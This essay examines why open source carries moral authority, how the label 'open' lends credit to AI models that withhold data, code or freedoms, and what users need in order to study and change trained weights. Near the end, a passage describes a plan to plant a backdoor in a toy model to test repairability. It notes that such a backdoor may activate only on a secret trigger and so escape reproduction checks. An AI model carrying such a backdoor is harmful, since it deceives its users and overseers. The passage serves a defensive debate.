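| Case | Only control matters | Only social benefit matters | Only quality matters | Only generosity matters |
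|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proprietary program better than any free rival | Wrong | Good, but should be free | Fine | No thanks due |
| A device that runs free code but rejects changed versions | Wrong | Disputed | Mostly fine | No thanks due |
| Openly developed software that restricts access to media | Wrong once locked into a device | Disputed | Good | Thanks due, mainly from media companies |
| A useful program its author never releases | Fine | A waste, perhaps wrong | Fine | No thanks due |
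| A gratis program without source code | Wrong | Good, but could do more | Suspect | Thanks due |
| A free program only its author understands | Fine, if permission is enough | Good, but could do more | Poor | Thanks due |

### A better program that nobody may change

Stallman imagines a "pure open source enthusiast" who would take a proprietary program if it were better, and a free software activist who would instead support a project to write a free replacement. He warns that the enthusiast's attitude rewards schemes that take away users' freedom. Few people fit either description exactly, and Stallman grants that some supporters of open source care about freedom.

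The Linux kernel developers faced this choice in 2002, when many of them began tracking their changes with BitKeeper, a proprietary program that its maker let them use without charge. In the GNU Project's *GNU & The Free Software Foundation*, a talk from 2004, Stallman complained that Torvalds was setting "a very public bad example" by using a nonfree program for this work. He said he wouldn't have made a fuss about private use, but Torvalds had invited other kernel developers to use it too. In 2005 the maker withdrew the offer, and Torvalds wrote a free replacement, Git, which most programmers now use. Stallman was right that the developers had come to depend on one company's goodwill. But an enthusiast could reply that they had three productive years and then replaced the program quickly.

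In the same talk Stallman said that a nonfree program is "worse than no program", because neither lets people do a job in freedom and the nonfree one may tempt them to give up their freedom. This is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose that only one program reads web pages aloud well enough for a blind student to finish her degree, and it is proprietary. Its maker may owe her the four freedoms, but she would be much worse off if nobody had written it. She has reason both to be grateful for how well the program works and to complain that its terms deny her control over it, so neither quality nor control alone can explain both reactions.

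The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, makes one exception to its rule against installing proprietary programs. According to the GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software*, it will install one temporarily to write a free replacement for it, as it did with the operating system Unix in the 1980s. The purpose is to give people more freedom later, so the exception doesn't cover convenience. The blind student could use it only if she was also writing a replacement.

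### Free code in a locked device

Many devices run only software with an authorised signature. The manufacturer signs its version with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before running the software. If the owner changes even one line, the check fails, and she can't sign the new version without the key. When a manufacturer uses this lock to stop owners from changing the free software on their devices, programmers call it tivoization, after the TiVo video recorder.

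The lock itself can be harmless. Corbet (2026) points out in *GPLv2 and installation requirements* that a laptop owner may want one to stop people from tampering with her machine. She then decides what the laptop will run, whereas tivoization leaves that decision with the manufacturer after it has sold the device.

TiVo may be a poor example of the practice named after it. The usual account, which Hill follows, is that the recorder would not run any version of Linux the company hadn't approved. Kühn (2021), who led the Free Software Foundation's enforcement of the GNU General Public License (GPL) against TiVo, remembers it differently in *“Tivoization” & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL*. As far as he knows, owners could always reinstall a changed version of Linux, but on models sold from 2006 TiVo's own proprietary recording program then stopped working. Stallman thought this illegitimate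 and wrote version 3 of the GPL partly to prevent it. Kühn thinks disabling the proprietary program does some good, because it gives the owner a reason to install a free one. So even people who put users' freedom first disagree about how much of a device its owner must control.

Torvalds kept Linux under version 2 of the licence. While others were drafting version 3, he called tivoization good and told the kernel's mailing list that he expected people who used his code to "give back in kind", with source code that he could use. He didn't ask for access to the hardware they sold, so a manufacturer that publishes its changes has done all he asked. An opponent replied that owners who can alter their devices also write improvements, so locks reduce contributions. People who care only about quality therefore have a reason to object to tivoization if the contributions lost from owners outweigh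 those that manufacturers would take elsewhere if locks were forbidden.

The effect on society is also disputed. Corbet thinks if Linux had adopted version 3, much of the industry might have abandoned it, and adds that "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all". But owners who can install changed software can keep an old television working after its maker stops supporting it, or remove the features that report what they watch. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends copyleft licences, described these benefits in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. According to its complaint, Vizio earns far more from advertising and customers' data than from selling televisions.

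In December 2025 the judge ruled that version 2 doesn't require Vizio to let owners reinstall changed software and still have a properly working television. Torvalds (2025), in *GPLv2 affirmation…*, welcomed the ruling as support for his view that the licence covers software and not hardware. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never asked for this. It wanted owners to be able to install changed versions of the copyleft programs even if Vizio's own television software then stopped working, just as nobody expects Microsoft Word to keep working on a laptop once Linux has replaced Windows. The Conservancy expected a trial in late 2026. But the court is interpreting a licence, and a manufacturer can comply with it and still treat customers unfairly.

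One person who replied to Torvalds's post observed that the customer owns the hardware once she has bought it. This seems right, and it makes the complaint about a locked television stronger than one about a proprietary photo editor. The manufacturer controls a thing she owns, and she can't escape that control by deleting a program. Publishing the source code doesn't answer her complaint, and it doesn't earn the manufacturer thanks for generosity, because the licence required it.

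Her claim is weaker if her mistakes could hurt other people. In a comment on Corbet's article, an engineer who had worked on potentially dangerous products doubted that owners would test their changes as thoroughly as the manufacturers had. The engineer proposed dividing such products into a protected part and a part that owners may change. That seems sensible for an X-ray machine, but the engineer agreed that televisions don't need it.

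### Open source restrictions on films and music

Some supporters of open source have proposed what Stallman calls "open source DRM". DRM, usually short for digital rights management, is software that limits what people can do with films or music. Programmers would develop the software in public, so that many people could find its weaknesses, and manufacturers would install it in devices that don't let their owners change it. The devices must block changes because owners could otherwise delete the restrictions.

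People who care only about quality should be pleased, since openness has made the program better at its job. An advocate of open source who objects that good software serves its users is judging the program by what it does to viewers, and Raymond's argument about finding faults gives him no reason to do that.

The social benefit depends on what the restrictions make possible. They stop a viewer from lending a film to a friend, but some viewers may gain if the restrictions also let a company rent the film for $4 to people who wouldn't pay $20 to own it. Viewers who rent still can't control their own devices, so they have the same complaint as the television owner, no matter how many volunteers helped write the code.

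### A program its author keeps

If a programmer keeps a program for her own use, nobody else can complain that she controls them through it. The GNU Project says that such a program counts as free software, "in a somewhat trivial sense", if its only user has the four freedoms. But it adds that "one might argue" that withholding a sufficiently important program wrongs humanity. It calls such cases rare and doesn't say whether it accepts the argument.

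Users' control can't explain this exception. Suppose a radiologist writes a program that finds tumours other doctors miss, and uses it only on her own patients. If she ought to share it, the reason is that other doctors' patients will die unnecessarily if she doesn't. This argument from social benefit seems very strong, but it depends on what the program does. If she had written a program equally good at designing poisons, concern for other people's lives would be a reason to keep it private.

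### Gratis programs and unreadable ones

Stallman calls price a "minor detail". He objects to both Photoshop, which is expensive, and the Uber app, which costs nothing. He is right that charging nothing doesn't prove generosity, since Uber earns money from the rides.

But suppose a retired teacher writes a program that helps dyslexic children read. She puts it online for free but keeps the source code private because she is embarrassed by it. Parents would thank her, though they might also wish that somebody else could check the program or repair it after her death. If only users' control over their software mattered, she would have done better not to release the program at all, which seems wrong.

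Now suppose she publishes the source code under a free licence, but it is such a tangle that nobody else can follow it. When someone at the 2004 talk complained about free programs that were hard to understand, Stallman answered that this wasn't the same as forbidding people to see the code, and that anyone who found it unclear could work on making it clearer. This is a fair defence of the teacher. (If she had scrambled the code on purpose and kept a readable copy, the scrambled version wouldn't count as source code.)

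However, Stallman's answer fits badly with his claim that the four freedoms give users control. The parents now have permission to change the program, but they can't change it until somebody untangles the code. A hired programmer can usually close this gap between permission and ability for ordinary programs, but the gap is much wider for trained models.

### Is published code a gift?

The parents think of the teacher's program as a gift, and advocates of open source often describe source code the same way. Stallman objects that if code is a gift, withholding it is legitimate. He is right about that much, because nobody has a duty to give a gift.

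But a gift can bring duties. A woman doesn't have to give her nephew her old car, but if she does, she mustn't keep a key and borrow the car whenever she likes. By Stallman's own standard, a programmer doesn't have to release a program, but anyone who does must pass on the four freedoms with it. The release can therefore be a gift even though passing on the freedoms is a duty. People can thank the programmer for the program and still think it would have been wrong to withhold the source code.

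The objection works better when users already have the program. Netscape distributed its browser for years without source code before publishing the code in 1998. If Stallman is right, withholding the code wronged its users, and they owed Netscape no thanks for ending that wrong.

Some contributors don't see their own work as a gift either. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, some felt obliged to contribute because they used open source software, so their work was more like returning a favor.

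Calling source code a gift may also lead users to accept it when the next version is proprietary, since someone who has received a gift has no grounds to complain if no more arrive. Stallman expects companies to keep tempting users back to proprietary software with practical advantages, and thinks users will refuse only if they value freedom for its own sake.

### Freedom alone, several grounds, or a convention

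On the simplest view, the norm's authority rests only on users' freedom. Stallman comes close to this view, although he also values the four freedoms for promoting "social solidarity". It explains why publishing the code doesn't excuse a locked television, but it doesn't easily explain why the radiologist should share her program or why the parents should thank the teacher. A defender could reply that these are matters of kindness and have nothing to do with the norm about source code. That is consistent, but much of the ordinary admiration for people who publish code is for their kindness, so the view explains only part of the attitude.

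Another answer is that freedom is one of several grounds for open source's authority, and that these grounds normally occur together. Stallman calls open source "a development methodology" and free software "a social movement", yet he observes that their supporters often cooperate on practical projects. This answer explains how people with different values could work on the same programs for decades, since a free licence usually gave each side what it wanted.

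The weakness of this answer is that people who can appeal to any of four reasons can justify almost any verdict afterwards, so they should say in advance what would change their judgement. If control is one of the reasons, a locked device should be less objectionable when its owner can unlock it by giving up a few features, as owners of Google's Chromebook laptops can. Corbet thinks a similar arrangement would probably satisfy the Conservancy in the Vizio case, as we would expect if control matters and comes in degrees.

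A sceptic might answer that publishing code is only a convention that works well, and that programmers use moral language to give it more weight. Torvalds's demand for code in return fits this account. The reaction to Vizio's original offence also fits. Vizio used Linux in its televisions without making the source code available, and both Torvalds and the Conservancy condemned this, although they agree about little else in the case.

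A convention can create real duties. If everyone in an office who finishes the coffee makes another pot, someone who drinks it every day but never makes any treats the others unfairly. But this duty doesn't bind people who never drink the coffee, so it can't support a complaint against a company that wrote all its own code. The sceptic also has trouble explaining why people criticise the convention itself. Version 2 of the GPL was an accepted rule, but Stallman rewrote it because he thought it let manufacturers wrong their customers. The sceptic can say that Stallman merely preferred a different convention, but still has to answer his argument that owners should control their devices.

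The cases suggest that open source's moral authority has several grounds, and that users' freedom is among the strongest when people can't easily avoid a program or device. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on judgements about cases, and existing loyalties may lead a kernel developer and a free software activist to disagree about the locked television. The tumour program is better evidence because hardly anyone has a loyalty that would affect their judgement of it, and the case is very hard to explain by freedom alone.

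Programmers could agree that a release was good without agreeing why, as long as their different grounds for approval led to the same judgment. When those grounds conflict, people can get credit on one ground for a release that fails on another. This already happens with ordinary software. In the Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026), Kühn describes vendors who put a copyleft licence on a program and then add a second file forbidding commercial changes. Other vendors let people share a program but not remove its advertising. Users who trust the name of the licence may discover the restriction only after planning a business around the program.

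The three answers also lead to different questions about a trained model. If freedom is the only ground, people should ask whether the model's recipients can really control it. If there are several grounds, they should also ask whom the model helps and whom it might hurt, and a release that gives users full control could still be wrong. If the norm is only a convention, they should ask whether it would work as well for models as it did for programs, and a laboratory that never relied on other people's models may owe nothing in return.

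## How the word "open" carries moral credit into AI

Programmers who value published code for different reasons can all use the term "open source" to express approval. For ordinary software, the term also means that the source code is public and that people may change and share it. This is often untrue of AI models described as "open source", but people who hear the description may still assume it and think well of the company that released the model for the same reasons they would if it had released open source software.

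### The halo effect

In a halo effect, people's overall impression of a person or thing influences how they judge its particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian teacher. In one he was friendly and respected his students, and in the other he was cold and distrusted them. Most students who saw the friendly version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Yet when 34 other students watched the films without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both.

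Most of the students who were asked denied that liking or disliking the teacher had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version wrongly thought that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, rather than the reverse.

A label can have a similar effect. Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025), in *The Organic Halo Effect*, asked 198 adults in France to judge whether each of twenty dishes had more or fewer calories than other brands' versions. Half the participants saw the dishes labelled as organic. The label describes how farmers grow food, not how many calories it has, and the calories were printed beside each picture. The label made no difference on average, but it led people to give lower estimates for rich dishes such as cheese pizza. This effect was stronger among people who said they often read nutritional information.

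Neither experiment shows how strongly the word "open" affects people's judgement of AI. A halo also isn't always a mistake. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* notes that a general impression can make specific judgements more accurate when it is a good guide to them. For software, "open source" was a good guide to whether people could read and change the code. The word causes problems when people keep relying on it after it stops being a good guide.

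### What newspapers tell their readers

Paris and colleagues observe that the word "open" brings positive associations with it from software. Their later study, *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon), examined how journalists use the word in 223 articles from six American, French and Chinese newspapers, published between 2020 and March 2025. Of the 156 articles in English, 146 described an AI system or model as "open source" at least once, and only four used "open weight". The articles contained 92 definitions of openness in AI, of which 35 mentioned source code, six mentioned weights and four mentioned data.

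Some journalists described AI products as more open than they were. Meta granted academics access to the first version of Llama case by case, and when somebody leaked the weights, it filed requests to have copies taken down. Yet a 2023 article described the model as software that anyone could freely copy, modify and reuse. Another article called DeepSeek's proprietary phone app "completely open-source" because the model behind it was downloadable.

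These could be ordinary mistakes about an unfamiliar technology, and the study didn't test what readers came to believe. But the journalists assumed that models had the properties of open source software, and that assumption would lead people to extend the software's moral credit to a model that hasn't earned it.

### What a company gains from the label

Companies have good reasons to want the label. Paris and colleagues cite research showing that openness can improve a company's reputation and help it recruit people who already know its systems. Openness can also win political support. The United Nations' advisory body on AI has described open sharing of models as important for building AI capacity around the world, and a government that accepts this has a reason to favour companies that share.

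In the European Union openness also has legal consequences. The AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give other documentation to companies that build the model into their products. A provider is exempt from both duties if it meets the following conditions, whose wording DataEthics.eu reproduces:

- it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it;
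- it publishes the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and usage;
- the model is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

On the same conditions, a provider outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the largest models are unlikely to qualify. Exempt providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A separate provision exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine.

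A company can't get these exemptions just by calling its model open source. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that permit only research or that cap the number of users. But the Act doesn't require an exempt provider to release its training data or training code, so it can comply and still keep secret much of what a programmer would expect "open source" to include.

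### Measuring the gap between label and practice

Critics use the term "open-washing" for companies that talk about openness to help their reputation or gain a legal advantage but withhold what would make their models fully open, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2024 survey by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University, who examined 45 systems that generate text or images. According to DataEthics.eu, they found that companies widely used "open source" for models that were at best open-weight, and that many withheld information about training.

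Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, reports more recent figures from a project that the Open Source Initiative supports. He collected data on about 20,000 Hugging Face models by searching for the tags "open" and "open source". He puts the share with no licence at about half in one place and nearly 60 percent in another. About 23 percent had the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Initiative approves. Someone who downloads an unlicensed "open" model may have no legal right to change it or pass it on. Toscano doesn't know whether the omissions are deliberate. Many are probably careless omissions by people sharing small experiments rather than open-washing, but they still make the label unreliable.

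Large developers are a better test because they have lawyers and choose their words carefully. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checks the documentation of 41 releases against 24 requirements concerning pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. It separates 27 releases that offered weights but little else from 14 whose developers also supplied substantial training code and data resources. The first group met 5.19 requirements on average and the second 16.07, partly because some of the requirements resemble the criteria used to divide the groups. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the requirement on access to training code, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the word "open" that the code was available for any of them.

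Open developers aren't always more transparent than closed ones, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their flagship models and business practices. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three far more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The published averages imply a score of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI as a group, whose flagship models were closed. A company can therefore publish weights and be secretive about nearly everything else. Meta's model wasn't necessarily harder to study than OpenAI's, though, because weights are themselves a disclosure that no company report can replace.

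The label "open" is sometimes mostly accurate. Swiss developers released the weights and the training and evaluation code of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) under Apache 2.0, and every dataset they used is public. Even they ask people to accept a use policy before downloading the model from Hugging Face.

### Llama's licences

Meta did more than any other company to get downloadable models called "open source", and its Llama series shows how many things that label can cover. The table lists the main licence terms alongside the scores from Islam and Zaman's audit.

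| Release | Main licence terms | Pretraining disclosure (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | Research only, with Meta approving each applicant | 10 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Commercial use allowed, but the largest companies need Meta's permission, and nobody may use the model's output to improve a rival language model | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | As before, except that people may use the output to improve another model if its name begins with "Llama" | 8 |

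Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need Meta's permission to use it, which Meta can refuse. All the licences since Llama 2 also list forbidden uses. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2's licence was not open source. It was clearly right, because the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against groups and fields of endeavour. The complaint about training data was more debatable, since the Initiative had not yet defined open source AI.

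Meta's licences became more permissive after Llama 1, but its disclosure never returned to the original level. In 2023, Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and gave the proportion from each. It published no equivalent breakdown for the later models in the audit. Of these releases, Llama 1 met the most disclosure requirements, but most people had no right to use it. Because licensing and disclosure moved in opposite directions, the single word "open" can't describe both changes.

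Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that excludes individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there, though they may use products that others build with the model. A programmer living in Lyon therefore has none of the four freedoms and may not build on Llama 4, although a programmer in Geneva may. Toscano suggests that Meta may have been responding to new regulation.

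Meta called Llama 3 "open source" when it announced the model in April 2024. When it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it used the more accurate term "open-weight" in the announcement's title. The French developer Mistral had already made the same change after critics accused it of open-washing, according to DataEthics.eu.

### What users mean by "open"

People who run models on their own computers mostly haven't been misled, although accusations of open-washing suggest that somebody has. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models this way. They used software to sort posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

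They found that members disagreed about the meaning of "open source". Some wanted everything needed to rebuild the model, including the data and training code. Others pointed out that open source licences had never required a program's icons and similar assets to be open, as long as users could substitute their own. This second group thought of weights the same way, so they considered a system open source if the code that runs the model was public. The comparison is weak because substituting different weights produces a different model, whereas a text editor with new icons is still the same editor.

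A third group, whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists, cared mainly about what they could do with a release. They knew they couldn't afford to retrain a large model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless". Meta's licence didn't trouble them because they expected to stay far below its commercial limits. One member wrote that Meta didn't owe anyone its models and asked the others to be more grateful. Members also understood that Meta hoped to profit from the projects others built on Llama, and they didn't object as long as both sides gained.

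The benefits they described were practical. One person used models in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another said unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest provider.

Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise about open-washing, because the forum's members know what is missing and accept it. That seems fair to those members, but they chose to join a forum about running open models, and the study doesn't show how many held each view. Legislators and newspaper readers who have never downloaded a model are much less likely to know what "open source" leaves out. The label can still mislead them, and they help decide which companies get political support.

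### Open on paper and closed in effect

The pragmatists don't mind the lack of training data, because they couldn't afford to use it. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West draw a harsher conclusion from the same fact. According to Lee and colleagues, they argue that even a "maximally open" release doesn't let most people take part in developing AI, because few can obtain the data centre and hardware required. Paris and colleagues also cite them for the points that independent auditors may lack the resources to examine a large model even when they have all its components, and that developers who build on one company's model may become locked into its ecosystem.

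This is a strong objection to a company's claim that its release has democratised AI, but a weaker one to the word "open". A developer that publishes its weights, data and code has withheld nothing that it could reasonably publish, and it can't be blamed for not supplying the computing power as well. The therapist in the forum also benefited, though she was never going to train a model. Widder and his colleagues are right that publishing files doesn't make people equal, but that doesn't make it dishonest to call the files open.

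### Whether the credit is deserved

Suppose a charity uses a Llama model to translate medical leaflets into Swahili. Patients benefit whatever Meta's motives were and whether or not its licence meets anyone's definition of "open". People can call a surgeon's operation good even if she performed it only for the fee. Similarly, they can credit Meta with the help its release gave without settling whether the release was a gift.

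But Meta's supporters can't use the leaflets to show that it respects users' freedom. A company earns that credit by giving users the four freedoms, and the programmer in Lyon got none of them from Llama 4. Users of some other models have most of the freedoms, but on uncertain terms. Toscano points out that DeepSeek's and Grok's licences refer to use policies, often on separate web pages, that can change over time. If a company can rewrite the list of forbidden uses whenever it likes, even users who approve of the present list depend on its goodwill. According to the argument from users' control, that dependence is objectionable even when nobody abuses it.

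Describing Meta's model as open does most users little wrong, since hardly any of them have 700 million customers or want to do anything on the forbidden list. A defender of Meta could therefore call the objection pedantic. But the description is still inaccurate, because giving nearly everyone permission is different from giving everyone a right.

Misplaced credit also harms developers who are more open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complained that rich companies were "taking oxygen out of the room" for smaller organisations with higher standards. Apertus's developers could use only data they could publicly identify. If a company can get the same praise for publishing weights alone, it has little reason to accept that restriction, and the people who did accept it get no recognition for it.

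Some of the pragmatists feared the opposite, that strict critics would discourage companies from releasing anything. This is a serious worry, because a partly open model is usually more useful to outsiders than one they can't download. But critics can thank a company for releasing its weights and still object when it calls them open source. Mistral changed its wording and went on publishing weights, which suggests that describing a release accurately is little burden to a company.

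"Open-weight" is also an imperfect label. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls it misleading, partly because people who have only the weights often can't verify a developer's claims about the model. The term is accurate for readers who know what weights are, but others may notice only the word "open".

### Distrusting a model because it is closed

The halo effect also works in reverse. Nisbett and Wilson's students found the cold teacher's accent irritating. People who dislike secrecy may similarly assume, without checking, that a closed model is less safe or its developer less honest. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA saw talk of "safety" as a cover for companies that wanted regulators to protect them from competition.

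Companies that sell access have an interest in exaggerating danger, but they can still be right about it. Two laboratories might both cite safety as their reason for keeping a model closed, when one found in testing that its model gave useful help with making a pathogen and the other only wants the subscription revenue. Anyone who always accepts that reason, or always distrusts it, will misjudge one of them.

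Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory has a good reason to keep its models closed just from the fact that they are closed, so some suspicion is reasonable until the laboratory offers evidence. A laboratory with a good reason could let independent experts repeat its tests under supervision, and could release its less capable models, to which the reason doesn't apply. If a laboratory refuses to do either, people have grounds to distrust it that don't depend on the word "closed".

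## What users of a trained model need in order to study and change it

The argument from users' control is about whether people with a copy of a model can control it, whatever its developer calls it. Freedom 1, the freedom to study a program and change it, requires source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of a program for changing it. For ordinary software, that is the text its programmers edit. A trained model has no such text. Some people think its preferred form is the weights, and others think it is the training data and training code. If the second view is right, people who have only the weights lack part of freedom 1.

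### Nineteen obscure numbers

In *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman showed why users need source code by printing a small program both as source code and as an executable. The program calculates the distance between two points. The source code is a few lines that look like algebra, while the executable is a list of nineteen numbers, starting with 1314258944 and −232267772. Stallman wrote that not even a good programmer could easily change these numbers to make the program do something different.

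A file of weights looks much like an executable program. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), and one of his readers added that weights are machine code. On this view, calling published weights open source is like calling any free-of-charge executable open source.

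Model weights are hard to read, like Stallman's nineteen numbers, but they can be changed by fine-tuning, and nothing similar works on his numbers. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN, one programmer said that an executable is good only for running, while weights can be used to build new models. Another replied that even experts struggle to correct a particular flaw in a model or to work out why it behaved as it did.

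A programmer usually has to understand some of the source code before she can improve it, so she uses the same text to study the program and to change it. But fine-tuning lets people change a model they don't understand. The best file for changing a model may therefore not be enough for studying it, and freedom 1 of the Free Software Definition covers both studying and changing.

### Changes that need only the weights

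The Open Source Initiative argues in its notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code. It says that data is important for studying a model but is not "what AI researchers and practitioners necessarily use" to modify one.

A company that wants its model to write better Swahili will usually train the existing weights further on Swahili text, since starting again would throw away everything the model had learned. If the preferred form for modifying a model is whatever people actually use to change it, then for most changes it is the weights and some new examples. The company does have one advantage over outsiders, which is that it can mix in some of the original data to keep the model from getting worse at English.

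Some programmers also think that recipients shouldn't demand more than a developer has. One LWN reader argued that if developers share everything they have, the gift is free, and people who want something else should do without. Another replied with the case of a company that sells a device containing an executable from a supplier who has lost the source code. The company is sharing all it has, but nobody would call the program free software. This reply seems to settle that sharing everything you have isn't enough to make a program free software. The company may still have done nothing wrong, because users can lack control over a program without anyone being to blame.

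### Changes that need the data

Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, considered a stricter rule in 2025. Under the proposal in its *General Resolution* (2025), a model without its original training data or training program would not have met the project's guidelines for free software, even under a free licence. The proposal's rationale is that training data is a model's source code, because a training program turns data into weights just as a compiler turns the source file of the text editor Emacs into an executable. Schneier likewise writes that the data is "how the model gets programmed".

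The comparison between training data and source code is imperfect, because the programmers of Emacs wrote its source file and can say what each line is for, but no developer wrote the trillions of words in a training set. Even the Free Software Foundation, which wants training data to be free, accepts that the parts of a model that aren't software have "no equivalent of 'source code'". A defender of the Open Source Initiative's definition welcomed the agreement on this point in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum. The case for data is stronger if it rests on what people can do with the data, whether or not the data counts as "source".

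In *Back to basics*, the LWN reader pabs (2025) offers a better principle, that free software should give recipients, as nearly as possible, the same access to a work as its author. Another reader in that discussion applied this to two kinds of bias, arguing that further training on suitable examples may correct a model that neglects some group of people, but that if a model has learned misogyny from its data, it is better to filter the text and train again from scratch than to try to train the misogyny out of the existing weights. This is plausible, although nobody in the discussion had tested it. A third reader pointed out that researchers are learning to edit a model's internal workings directly. If they succeed, users will need the training data less often.

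According to Debian's rationale, weights alone are also not enough to adapt the way a model splits text into tokens for a new language, or to let it read longer documents. This is only partly true, since programmers outside Meta added Chinese vocabulary to early Llama models by training them further on their own Chinese text. They did this without the original training data, though it would have helped.

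Access to the training data makes a clearer difference to studying a model. If a programmer suspects that a model reproduces code under the GNU General Public License without mentioning the licence, she can recognise a copied passage in its output, but without the data she can't find out how much such code the developer trained it on.

Mo Zhou, who wrote the Debian proposal, also worried about sabotage. In Zhou (2025), *withdrawing Proposal A*, he announced a plan to plant a backdoor in a toy model on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He wanted people who regard weights as the preferred form to explain how they would repair the model by editing its weights. Published data would help if the backdoor came from poisoned examples, because people could remove them and train again. But a developer who published clean data and trained the model on something else would be caught only if someone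 retrained the model and compared the results. Even this might fail, since Debian counts a model as reproduced if its behaviour is "very similar or identical", and a backdoored model may behave differently only when someone uses the secret trigger.

The preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change. A developer would work from the weights to give the model a new house style, but from the data and training code to remove the influence of a million web pages. A developer who has kept all of these can use whichever is best for the change.

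### A model trained on private scans

The organisations that have taken positions on what users need disagree most clearly about data that a developer has good reason to withhold. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in its patients' scans. It publishes the weights, all the code and a detailed description of the scans, but not the scans themselves.

The Open Source Initiative would count this model as open source AI. Its 2024 definition requires the weights and other parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024). That information includes lists of the public data and the data available from third parties, according to All Things Open. The Initiative didn't require the data itself because that would have ruled out every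 model built on private records. In a comment on Schneier's article, Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, said that developers must release all the data they can legally share. This is stricter than the wording he went on to quote, which requires only information about the data.

Katie Steen-James restated the Open Source Initiative's position in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026). She writes that open weights let people exercise "some freedoms, but not all, and only to a certain degree". They can run a model on their own machines and fine-tune it, but they can modify it only to a limited extent and can't fully study it. If they also have the training code and "either the training data or a detailed account" of it, she says, they can exercise all four freedoms without restriction.

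Her own example supports the demand for data better than it supports the Initiative's definition. Researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise or forget it. They used Olmo's full training data and copies of the model saved during training. A detailed description of the data would not have been enough for that experiment.

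The Free Software Foundation would call the hospital's model nonfree. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes the Foundation's view that a machine learning application is free only if "all its training data and the related scripts for processing it" respect the four freedoms. But the Foundation accepts that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. In that case, using the nonfree application "could be ethically excusable" if it helps someone do a specialised job vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The Foundation would consider this use just only if the application's software is free and users receive the whole application in a form that lets them train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

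This exception wouldn't cover an entertainment chatbot, or a company that hides its data because it copied books illegally. But it is a notable concession from the Foundation, whose founder once called a nonfree program worse than none. Patients' privacy can justify withholding something users need for full control, and the value of a diagnosis can excuse using the result. So the Foundation accepts that other people's interests can sometimes outweigh users' freedom.

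The Foundation has not finished its criteria. In February 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz, its executive director and licensing manager, described them in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* as a work in progress with no deadline. They were firm that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, but they left open whether people can justify using an application with no available training data. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 the Foundation said users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the software's source code. The December issue of its *Free Software Supporter* (2026) announces no final criteria, and the Foundation doesn't seem to have published any elsewhere.

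Debian's proposal would have kept the hospital's model out of the main section of its archive, without deciding whether the section for nonfree software could include it. Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, before any vote, because he thought the community was unprepared. People with other views had had too little time to write alternatives, and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Debian voted on language models in August 2026, but its *General Resolution* (2026) concerned their use by contributors, so the project still has no official position on training data.

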